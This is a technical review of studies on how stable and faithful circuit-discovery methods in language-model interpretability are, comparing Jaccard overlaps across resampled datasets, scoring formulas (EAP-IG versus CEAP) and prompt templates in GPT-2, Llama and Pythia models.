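Méloux and colleagues tested whether a circuit search returns the same edges when the data is resampled. In the ICML 2026 version of their study, they ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled datasets for each combination of model and task. When they compared the resulting circuits in pairs, on average only 56% of the edges that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

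### An average, an estimate and a cutoff

Let $s_e(x)$ be the effect of edge $e$ on prompt $x$, meaning how much the output changes when the edge is ablated. The edge's importance for the task is the average effect $\mu_e$ over all prompts, which researchers estimate from a sample of $n$:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_x\,[s_e(x)] \qquad\qquad \hat\mu_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_e(x_i)$$

They then sort the edges by the absolute value of $\hat\mu_e$ and keep the top ones. Méloux and colleagues argue that every stage introduces variation. The effect varies from prompt to prompt, fast methods such as EAP add their own error, and the selection turns small differences in the estimates into different circuits.

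### Exact effects and fast estimates

Méloux and colleagues measured the first two stages in GPT-2 small. They calculated the exact effect of ablating each edge on each prompt and compared it with EAP's estimate. The standard deviation across prompts was typically about half the mean for the exact effects, but often larger than the mean for the EAP estimates. On IOI prompts, EAP generally gave a lower mean and standard deviation than exact ablation, but the mean fell by a larger proportion, so the relative spread was wider.

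They conclude that an edge's effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". That is a fair description of its effect on single prompts, but circuits are based on averages. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error of an average over 100 independent prompts is 5% of the mean, and over 10,000 prompts it is 0.5%. How precise the average needs to be depends on how much the edges near the cutoff differ in average effect.

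Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.050 and 0.048, and only one of them fits in the circuit. The table shows how often a sample would put them in the wrong order, if their errors are independent and roughly normal:

| Standard deviation of each edge's effect | 100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half its mean | 28% | less than 0.001% |
| 1.5 times its mean | 42% | 3% |

With 100 prompts, the choice between these edges is only slightly more accurate than chance, even with exact effects. With 10,000 prompts, exact effects almost always put the edges in the right order, but the noisier estimates still sometimes get the order wrong.

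The relative spread can also exaggerate instability. An edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others may have a mean close to zero, which inflates the ratio just as near-zero denominators inflated faithfulness scores on single prompts. Such edges usually rank far below the cutoff, so their instability doesn't affect the circuit.

### Bootstraps, new datasets and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues ran the full experiment on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is Llama-3.2-1B trained further to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and a simple form of subject-verb agreement with prompts such as "The worker". They report results for eight of the nine combinations of model and task, omitting greater-than in GPT-2 small.

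The original dataset was changed in three ways. Bootstrapping samples prompts from it with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The second method generates new prompts for the same task, and the third paraphrases the original prompts.

To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

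If two circuits each have $k$ edges and share $s$ of them, their Jaccard index is $J = s/(2k-s)$. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges contain 128 distinct edges between them, so their index is 72/128, or 0.56. This is lower than the 72% of each circuit's edges that also appear in the other.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Edges shared by two 100-edge circuits | Average circuit error |
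|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 72 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 88 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 89 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues followed the common practice of measuring circuit error (how often the circuit and the full model disagree) on the same prompts they used to find the circuit. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how closely a circuit would match the full model on other prompts.

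The error varied much less than the edges did. Its standard deviation was between 2 and 5 percentage points across bootstrap datasets, depending on the model and task, and between 0.6 and 1.9 points across new datasets. Some of this variation is sampling noise in the test prompts, which would appear even if the circuit never changed.

If two researchers each generated their own prompts, as in the second row, about 88 of 100 edges would reappear, so their circuits would differ noticeably but not completely. Méloux and colleagues suggest a larger difference in a summary for a general audience, where they write that two researchers studying the same model and task "could easily reach completely different conclusions".

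### Comparing like with like

The averages in the table do not cover the same experiments. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, because a grammar generates them, so the third row covers only IOI and greater-than. Agreement circuits had by far the highest errors in the two Llama models, between 74% and 80%, and they raise the averages in the other two rows. Without them, the results look like this:

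| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bootstrap | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

*Averages over the five combinations that include all three changes, calculated from the rounded results for each.*

Paraphrasing now gives nearly the same error as new datasets, instead of half as much. The bootstrap now looks even worse.

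One possible reason is that a bootstrap dataset contains less information than the original. The probability that a given prompt is never drawn in $n$ draws is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is close to $1/e$, or 37%, for large $n$. A bootstrap dataset therefore contains about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original, and the rest of it is repeats.

But repeats should not make two bootstrap circuits differ more than two circuits from new datasets of the same size. Because of them, the average over a bootstrap dataset is only about as close to the true average as one over $n/2$ new prompts. Two bootstrap datasets from the same original also share that original's error, however, which cancels out when researchers compare them with each other. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an edge's effect across prompts, then the difference between two estimates has a variance of about

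$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

in both cases. This match is the reason statisticians use the bootstrap as a substitute for collecting new data.

A more likely reason is that the original and new datasets were different in kind. For IOI and greater-than, Méloux and colleagues used both the fixed datasets of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov and the generators from the papers that introduced the tasks. Presumably they bootstrapped the fixed datasets and drew the new ones from the generators. In Llama-3.2-1B, IOI circuits averaged an error of 66% on bootstrap datasets but 15% on new ones. A single search on the original dataset, without resampling, gave an error of 65%, so the bootstrap did not cause the high error.

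The comparison is cleaner for subject-verb agreement because all its prompts come from one generator, and the gap is smaller on this task. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Jaccard index was 0.66 for bootstrap datasets and 0.80 for new ones. In the Instruct version, it was 0.69 and 0.77.

The datasets may also have differed in size. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the error had a standard deviation of 5 points across bootstrap datasets and 1.3 points across new ones. If the circuits behaved identically every time, sampling noise alone would produce these standard deviations with about 90 and 760 prompts respectively. This is only weak evidence, because changes in the circuits could account for some of the 5 points, but smaller datasets would also explain the lower overlap.

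### Very small circuits that do very little

Most of these circuits are tiny. The search starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more, up to 2,000, until a path connects the input to the output. It stops there even if the circuit is unfaithful. Removing edges that lead nowhere can then leave far fewer than 30 edges.

The Jaccard index changes in large steps when circuits are small. Two seven-edge circuits have an index of 0.75 if they differ in one edge and 0.56 if they differ in two. An index of 0.56 can therefore mean that two edges out of seven have changed, or that 28 out of 100 have.

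The small size also matters in a second experiment, in which Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the settings of the search. They tried seven combinations of scoring method, way of combining scores across prompts, and type of ablation. For each task they then compared the seven circuits with a median circuit. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

| Task | Edges in the circuit | Jaccard index with the median circuit | Circuit error |
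|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Greater-than | 10–33 | 0.086–1 | 19–41% |
| IOI | 3–12 | 0.071–1 | 69–82% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 16–25 | 0.531–1 | 73–76% |

An index of 0.071 means two circuits have almost nothing in common. Because researchers choose different settings in practice, this result is the best support for the claim that they could reach different conclusions about the same model and task.

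The errors suggest a problem with the circuits themselves. Five of the seven combinations use resample ablation. On IOI, these five produced circuits with 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 edges, some with very little overlap, yet all five had an error of 69%. On greater-than, the five circuits had 10 to 23 edges, and all had an error of 20%. The error changed only with the type of ablation.

The simplest explanation is that none of these circuits contributes much to the output. If the output comes almost entirely from the ablated part of the model, it hardly matters which few edges are left active. Testing a circuit with no edges would settle the question, because its error should be about the same if this explanation is right. In that case, the experiment shows that the list of the top few edges is unstable, but not that a circuit large enough to perform the task would be.

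The KL divergences seem too small given the high errors. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit and the full model make different predictions on 66% of prompts, but the average KL divergence over bootstrap datasets is 0.0000055, which would make their outputs almost identical. The code may have averaged over the whole vocabulary as well as over prompts, as PyTorch's KL function does by default. Multiplying by the 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary gives a more believable 0.7.

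GPT-2 small had lower errors and more stable circuits than the Llama models. Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits may be harder to find in larger models. The fixed starting point of 30 edges could contribute to the difference. Llama-3.2-1B has 512 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small, and the number of edges grows faster than the number of heads, so 30 edges are a much smaller share of the Llama model.

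GPT-2 small's circuits were most stable on subject-verb agreement, where every bootstrap dataset gave the same circuit (a Jaccard index of 1). This result is also the least informative, because the circuit has only one edge, which must run directly from the input to the output and so includes no attention heads or MLPs. Without this combination of model and task, the average Jaccard index for the bootstrap falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

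### A minimum index of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely repeating discovery on bootstrap datasets and reporting both the average Jaccard index and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error. They propose 0.8 as the minimum index for a stable circuit, which means two 100-edge circuits must share at least 89 edges.

Only one of their own eight circuits, the one-edge circuit, meets this standard of 0.8 under the bootstrap. Four of the eight meet it on new datasets, as do three of the five they tested on paraphrases.

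A fixed minimum is stricter for small circuits than for large ones. Replacing one edge in a circuit of $k$ edges gives an index of $(k-1)/(k+1)$, which is below 0.8 whenever $k$ is less than 9, so a six-edge circuit fails if a single edge changes. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges have an expected index of about 0.82, so circuits that large would usually pass even if the search did no better than chance. Reporting the index expected by chance for circuits of the same size would make a measured index easier to interpret.

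A stable circuit can still be unfaithful. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues replaced the usual corrupted prompts with random noise added to GPT-2 small's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input. As they increased the noise, the circuits at first became less faithful and less stable. Above an amplitude of 0.5, the circuits became more stable again but did not reproduce the model's behaviour, so a high Jaccard index is useful only alongside a low error.

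### Whether the model has one circuit or several

In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices formed several separate clusters. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the search may settle on one of several distinct circuits, each stable. This would fit with non-identifiability, the broader worry that several incompatible circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well, so that no amount of data could single one out.

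The clusters could also come from the way the search works. It builds a circuit by following connections, and it removes any edge that no longer lies on a path from the input to the output. If one edge near the cutoff drops out, the search may remove a chain of edges with it. The circuits would then fall into two groups, one with the chain and one without, even if the model performed the task in only one way.

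Too little data can be expected to produce unstable results whether or not a unique circuit exists. Using more prompts can help distinguish these cases. If one set of edges has clearly larger average effects than the rest, the discovered circuits should become more alike as prompts are added. If the circuits still differ when the estimates are very precise, sampling noise is no longer a good explanation. Even then, circuits with different edges may do the same job, so comparing edges alone cannot show that the circuits are incompatible explanations.

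### Conductance in place of integrated gradients

Wu and colleagues argue that EAP-IG's scoring formula causes some of the instability, and that the formula in their own method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), reduces it.

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation $a$ by the average gradient over $K$ equal steps from the corrupted input to the clean one. With $M$ for the output measure, $x^k$ for the input after $k$ steps and $a^k$ for the activation at that point, the EAP-IG score is

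$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\,\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

The CEAP score is

$$I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

An edge carries many activations, so each method adds up their scores to get the score for the edge.

The two formulas use the same gradients but weight them differently. EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, as if the activation moved equally far each time, but equal steps in the input can produce unequal steps in the activation because the layers in between are nonlinear. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. A steep gradient should count for little if the activation hardly moves there.

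Wu and colleagues give an example in which this changes the ranking. A function has two branches whose outputs are added together, and the input moves from 0 to 3 in three steps:

| Step | Branch 1: change in activation | Branch 1: gradient | Branch 2: change in activation | Branch 2: gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

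Branch 1 moves furthest in the second step, where its movement has no effect on the output. Multiplying each change by its gradient gives a total effect of 2/3 for branch 1 and 1 for branch 2, and these are also the CEAP scores. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient. This gives 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11, for branch 1 and 3 × 1/3, or 1, for branch 2. EAP-IG therefore ranks branch 1 first, although branch 2 contributes more. (The paper's own EAP-IG scores are three times as large for both branches, because the calculation drops a factor of 1/3, but the ranking is the same.)

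Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks branches correctly in functions of this kind, a property they call additive order preservation, and that EAP-IG does not. A transformer's residual stream is a sum of this sort, but later layers process the sum in nonlinear ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for a whole language model. The proof also isn't directly about stability. Wu and colleagues think correct ranking and stability are connected because they regard EAP-IG as a noisy version of CEAP.

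### Four samples from ten thousand prompts

To test this, Wu and colleagues generated about 10,000 prompts for each task and drew four samples of 1,000 prompts without replacement. They ran both methods on each sample and calculated the Jaccard index for each of the six pairs of circuits. They did this for IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, over a range of circuit sizes. Both methods used 200 steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

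CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did. Both methods used the same prompts and selected the same number of edges, so only the scoring formula could plausibly cause a consistent difference. The size of the improvement in any one comparison is less certain because the six pairs come from only four circuits.

A method could get a high Jaccard index by returning the same edges for every task, so Wu and colleagues also checked the circuits' unfaithfulness. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, but not consistently better. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP needed fewer edges than EAP-IG to reach low unfaithfulness for nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive.

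Wu and colleagues suggest why better scores may not produce more faithful circuits. Both methods score edges while the whole model moves smoothly from the corrupted input to the clean one. When the circuit is tested, the ablated edges stay at their corrupted values, so the remaining activations no longer follow the path used for scoring. The resulting error may be larger than the difference between the two formulas.

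The experiment doesn't directly contradict the low overlap that Méloux and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues drew separate samples instead of bootstrapping and fixed the number of edges in advance, often at several hundred, so EAP-IG's circuits may also have been more stable than in the earlier study. CEAP can remove some of the noise that the scoring formula adds, but an edge's effect would still vary between prompts even with exact measurement. Wu and colleagues also searched each template separately because they had found that different templates lead to different circuits. Drawing more prompts from the same templates cannot reduce this variation.

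## The same task in different sentence templates

Most circuit studies mix prompts from several templates and report one score for the whole task. The 87% score for IOI, for example, covers 15 templates in two name orders. If the model uses different edges for different templates, as Wu and colleagues found, a pooled score covers several mechanisms and may not be accurate for any of them.

### What pooling does to a score

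Suppose a circuit recovers 100% of the full model's logit difference on template A and 40% on template B. If the full model's logit difference is the same on both templates and each supplies half of the prompts, the pooled score is 70%. A circuit that recovers 70% on both templates would get the same score, so readers can't tell from the pooled score that the whole shortfall is on template B. The pooled score also depends on the mix of prompts, as it does for the two name orders in IOI, and on how strongly the full model prefers the right answer on each template.

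Pooling also affects which edges enter the circuit, because the search ranks them by their average effect over all prompts. Here are three hypothetical edges:

| Edge | Effect on template A | Effect on template B | Pooled average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The search ranks edge 2 highest, although edge 1 matters more on template A. It discards edge 3, which matters on both templates. A pooled circuit therefore tends to consist of edges the templates share, which can make the model's mechanism look more uniform than it is.

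### Prompts that should break the published algorithm

An early test of the IOI circuit on other kinds of prompt shows that a pooled score can be misleading. Wang and colleagues had summarised the circuit as an algorithm that finds the names in the prompt, discards any name that repeats, and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote two kinds of prompt on which this algorithm should fail.

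The DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" between the opening clause about John and Mary and the final "John gave a drink to", so both names appear twice. An algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output. The TripleIO prompts add another sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times and John twice. An algorithm that suppresses the most frequent name should output "John", which is wrong.

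Nainani and colleagues ran GPT-2 small and the published circuit on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The full model still scores the right name higher, though by a smaller margin. The circuit outperforms the model on both variants, so it does the task well but no longer matches the model. An even mix of original and DoubleIO prompts would hide this mismatch, because the ratio of averages would be 5.841 / 5.602, or 104%, even though the circuit is 10 points too low on the original prompts and 29 points too high on DoubleIO.

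The circuit succeeds because of the ablation. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive input only from the second "John", because only John repeats in the original prompts. Mean ablation cuts these heads off from the second "Mary", so the circuit doesn't detect that Mary repeats too, and it suppresses John as usual. In the full model, head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), which helps to suppress the repeated name, attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, where S2 is their label for the second mention of the subject, John.

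Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing paths. Adding ten edges from the second "Mary" to the original 110 brought the DoubleIO score down from 129% to 77%. Adding another ten from the third "Mary" gave a TripleIO score of 79%. The new circuits contain every head and edge of the original, which makes up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit and 85% of the TripleIO circuit. The researchers conclude from this that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well.

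Some of this overlap was guaranteed because they started with the original circuit and only added to it. But when they measured the effect of every head in the model on the new prompts, the important heads were the same as before. The variants only add a sentence or two to the original prompts, so they provide little evidence about wordings that differ more.

Even among the DoubleIO prompts, the full model's logit difference varied with name order, from about 2.8 when the right name came first to 1.2 when it came second. Nainani and colleagues note that the overall figure averages the two. They traced the gap partly to head 2.2, which attends much more to whichever name comes first.

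### A separate circuit for each prompt

Wu and colleagues compared templates by using their CEAP method to find a separate circuit for every prompt, rather than starting from a known circuit. They used 1,000 prompts for each task and calculated the Jaccard index for each pair of circuits. In most cases they chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness was below 0.2. They also ranked all the edges in the model for each prompt and drew a map that places prompts with similar rankings close together.

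Wu and colleagues' agreement prompts use 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. The map showed the same two groups. Wu and colleagues also report that circuits differ by template in IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. The division in GPT-2 small is much sharper than what Méloux and colleagues found with paraphrases, where the average index was 0.80, but they compared very small circuits based on averages over many prompts.

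The position of the noun that determines the verb may explain the two groups. In some templates, such as "The teachers the parent", this noun is the last word of the prompt. In others, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", it comes several words earlier, so attention heads must carry its number forward. The model therefore has an extra step to perform in the second kind of template, even though the grammatical rule is the same.

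The results for the other two tasks are harder to interpret. For IOI in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model, so the circuits that Wu and colleagues compared were still quite incomplete. At that size, two random circuits would have an index of about 0.10. For greater-than, the paper lists a single frame, "The [noun] lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13", so differences within it would have to come from the noun or the start year rather than the wording of the sentence.

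Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits of two agreement prompts in GPT-2 small to see whether circuits from different templates are interchangeable. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.13. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 17.

| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Full model | Own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
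| The senators like to watch television shows and | The senator likes to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | The teachers the parents | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

*Probability of the verbs that fit the clean prompt minus that of the verbs that fit the corrupted one.*

On the "teachers" prompt, the borrowed circuit favours the wrong form of the verb. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the circuit pushing the output in the opposite direction to the intended one, but the number alone does not show that. The circuit may instead have had little effect, because an empty circuit would give the output for the corrupted prompt, which should also favour the wrong form.

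The swap worked much better on the "senators" prompt. If the corrupted prompt favours singular verbs, as it should, the borrowed circuit recovered at least 73% of the full model's effect. The two circuits have the same low overlap in both tests, yet only one transferred fairly well. The result is also evidence against a complete separation between frames that end in the decisive noun and frames that don't.

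### Weight-sparse models

A model with fewer connections might have to use the same circuit for every template. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models whose weights are mostly zero. They describe the resulting circuits as global, meaning that the circuits do not depend on the individual example. Wu and colleagues tested these models, which work on computer code, with two Python tasks. In the quotes task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the branch task, it has to predict a colon and a new line after "else" but not after "elif", which needs a condition first.

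They found a circuit for each prompt, containing about 5.2% of the model's edges, and compared circuits from different templates. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the average Jaccard index rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotes task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the branch task. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount. When few connections are available, any two circuits are more likely to use the same ones, so the increase doesn't show that the model had merged its ways of handling different templates.

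Ordinary dense models did about as well:

| Model | Quotes task | Branch task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Dense, smaller | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Dense, larger | 0.37 | 0.39 |

*Average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates.*

The larger dense model is closest in performance to the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights. The two had the same overlap on the branch task, but the dense model had more overlap on the quotes task. When training also limited the number of nonzero activations, overlap fell further, to between 0.21 and 0.26 on the quotes task.

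All of these values are far above the 0.03 expected for random circuits of this size, so the templates share a good part of their circuits. The true overlap might be even higher, because the circuits may include edges they don't need, and these can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting how the model performs the task. Nearly all the circuits matched their models almost perfectly, which suggests that smaller ones might have been enough.

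### Prompt families in three models

Franco and colleagues also traced a circuit for each prompt, using ACC++, their method for finding the signals that direct each head's attention. How strongly a head attends from one word to another depends on a score, which, apart from a constant, they write as

$$\sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ is the residual stream at the word the head attends from, and $x_s$ is the stream at the word it attends to. The head's weights determine the paired directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ and the strength $\sigma_k$ of each pair. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs. A signal is what an earlier component adds to the stream along one of these directions.

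ACC++ traces backwards from the components that directly raise the logit of the right name. For each attention head among them, it removes the most important signals until the attention weight falls below 2.5 times what it would be if attention were spread evenly over the available words. It then repeats the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced the ones that each model answered correctly. They then grouped the resulting circuits by shared signals.

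| Model | Average number of signals per circuit | Range across the 15 wordings | What the groups follow |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-2 small | 224 | 171–290 | Name order |
| Pythia-160M | 203 | 130–272 | Wording |
| Gemma-2 2B | 375 | 140–647 | Neither clearly |

Circuits in GPT-2 small divide clearly by name order, which fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the published circuit scores higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. Pythia-160M is similar to GPT-2 small in size and design, but its circuits vary mainly with the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits for two prompts with the same wording or name order were hardly more alike than those for two prompts chosen at random.

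Some of the low overlap in Gemma-2 2B comes from differences in circuit size. A circuit with 140 signals and one with 647 can have a Jaccard index of at most 140/647, or about 0.22, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

How distinct the groups are also depends on how finely researchers compare the circuits. The groups were least distinct when Franco and colleagues compared only heads and MLPs, clearer with edges, and clearest with signals. The templates largely use the same components, but connect them differently or send different information between them. Similarly, when given equivalent prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, Gemma-2 2B used mostly the same heads and MLPs for all four languages, but its signals grouped by language.

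### Different edges and different computations

A low Jaccard index does not by itself mean that the model computes the answer differently. To compare what the circuits do, Franco and colleagues chose a representative circuit for each group, the one with the highest average overlap with the others, and measured how similar the signals entering each head were. The ABBA and BABA representatives for GPT-2 small contain three kinds of case:

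- Head 5.9 is in both circuits and receives nearly the same signals.
- Head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit and head 3.2 in the BABA circuit receive similar signals. They may do the same job, but the Jaccard index counts them as a difference.
- Head 9.9, which copies the right name to the output, is in both circuits but receives very different signals. A comparison of heads counts it as a match.

Overlap can therefore understate or overstate how alike two computations are.

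Franco and colleagues suggest that head 9.9 uses different signals to find the right name in the two templates. In a BABA prompt, the right name is the second of the pair, as in "Jack and Kelly", and four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item. Another head adds the same mark at the end of the prompt, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two marks match. In an ABBA prompt, the right name comes first, so this mark can't identify it, and the head relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

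If this is right, GPT-2 small has two somewhat different ways to perform the task. A language model wrote the descriptions after looking at texts in which each signal was strong. In a separate check, 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 small reliably distinguished such texts from random ones, but only 31% of those for Gemma-2 2B did.

The groups in Pythia-160M can reflect much smaller differences. Franco and colleagues compared a prompt about two people "working at the store" with one about two people "commuting to the station". In both circuits, mostly the same heads did the same things. One difference was an additional step the model used in the "commuting" prompt to tell apart two occurrences of the word "to". A researcher who looked only at the groups might take this for a separate mechanism.

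Other evidence suggests that many templates share an internal structure. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for a limited set of activation directions, called a core, that controls the answer to IOI prompts written in 165 templates. In all six models it tested, from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-3.1, flipping the core reversed the choice between the two names. Circuits can share a core and still have different edges, because different heads can write to the same directions. But the larger models' cores had dozens of dimensions or more, so different templates might use different parts of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests more directly whether circuits with different edges can do the same work.

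### Describing families or giving up on a complete circuit

Franco and colleagues conclude that researchers should describe each family of prompts by its representative circuit instead of looking for one circuit per task. They also suggest that mixing families could explain some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found, because each sample would contain the families in slightly different proportions. The proposal works best where clear families exist, as in GPT-2 small. It is less useful for Gemma-2 2B, where neither the wording nor the name order predicts which circuits will be alike. Franco and colleagues chose the representatives for their overlap with other circuits, which does not guarantee a high faithfulness score on the rest of the family.

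Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic and doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be expressed in a practically unlimited number of templates. They also warn that changing a known circuit to control a model's behaviour may not work on untested wordings. They suggest using the overlap between templates as a rough guide to how far to trust such a change.

A limited number of circuits could still cover an unlimited number of templates. In their agreement experiment, 15 frames produced only two groups. Two circuits could cover most of the task if new frames kept falling into these groups, but the pessimism would be justified if every few frames produced a new one. Researchers could test this by discovering circuits on some templates, measuring their faithfulness on others, and checking whether new groups stop appearing as they add templates.

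Wu and colleagues also consider defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Every task would then have a complete circuit by definition, but nobody could tell in advance which prompts belonged to the task. Wu and Barez avoid this problem by explaining one answer at a time, but each explanation may not apply to the next prompt.

Researchers who generate prompts from templates know which template each prompt came from, so they can report a faithfulness score for each template alongside the average. If a circuit scores close to 87% on every template, the 13-point shortfall may well have a common cause. If the scores range from 40% to 100%, the lowest-scoring templates are the place to look for missing edges.

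## Seventy-five circuits from repeated discovery runs

Two circuits with a low Jaccard index between them may do different work, or they may do the same work through different edges. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by discovering 75 circuits for one task, keeping the prompt format fixed and changing only the words. They then tested each circuit on the other circuits' prompts.

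### Copying common and rare words

In the task, literal sequence copying, each prompt starts with six random words, the last of which is the target. Ten unrelated words come next, followed by the first five words again. The model should then produce the target, since that word followed the same five words earlier. The corrupted prompt replaces the repetition with random words, so it no longer indicates that the target comes next.

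Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data of the Pythia models. Words in the most common band are typically about 40 times as frequent as those in the rarest. Each band has 703 words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, draws on all four bands in proportion to word frequency.

They used five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and made three draws for each model and condition. Each draw had 1,500 new prompts, of which they set aside 1,050 for discovery and 225 for the final test. They then used ACDC to choose the edges, with resample ablation and one threshold per model. The test prompts played no part in discovery, whereas Méloux and colleagues had scored circuits on the same prompts used to discover them.

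The main score is accuracy, the share of test prompts on which the circuit ranks the target first. It measures how well the circuit does the task, not how closely it matches the model. The difference is minor for the four larger models because they are right on 96% to 99% of the prompts. Pythia-70M is right on only 49%, so its results are harder to interpret.

### Different edges, similar accuracy

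| Model | Edges in circuit | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy, own draw | Accuracy, another draw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-70M | 409 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 41.7% | 41.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 1,407 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 3,581 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 915 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,277 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 87.9% | 89.4% |

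*Averages over conditions and draws. "Another draw" means new prompts from the same band.*

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.385 share about 56% of their edges. Agreement among all three draws is lower. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges found in at least one draw for a band appeared in all three, compared with 68% to 73% in Pythia-70M.

Changing the frequency band lowered the index by another 0.013 to 0.032, a small but statistically reliable drop in every model. In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit for common words and one for rare words would have an index of about 0.37, but the repeated draws show that almost all of this difference would appear without any change in word frequency. A researcher who had only those two circuits might conclude from the index that the model handles common and rare words differently.

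Overlap tends to be lower in the larger models, but they also had fewer discovery prompts. The ACDC software used only one batch of prompts, and memory limits made the batches smaller for larger models: 256 prompts for the two smallest, 128 for Pythia-410M, 96 for Pythia-1B and 64 for Pythia-1.4B. Fewer prompts give noisier estimates of each edge's effect, but this can't fully explain the lower overlap, because the index already drops from 0.795 to 0.589 between the two models with 256 prompts. Part of the difference is also due to chance. The Pythia-70M circuits contain 31% of the model's edges, and random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.18, compared with 0.01 for random circuits the size of Pythia-1.4B's.

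A circuit's accuracy on another draw's prompts was between 0.990 and 1.017 times its accuracy on the prompts ACDC had used to find it. So on average, a circuit did about as well on new prompts as the circuit ACDC had found for those prompts.

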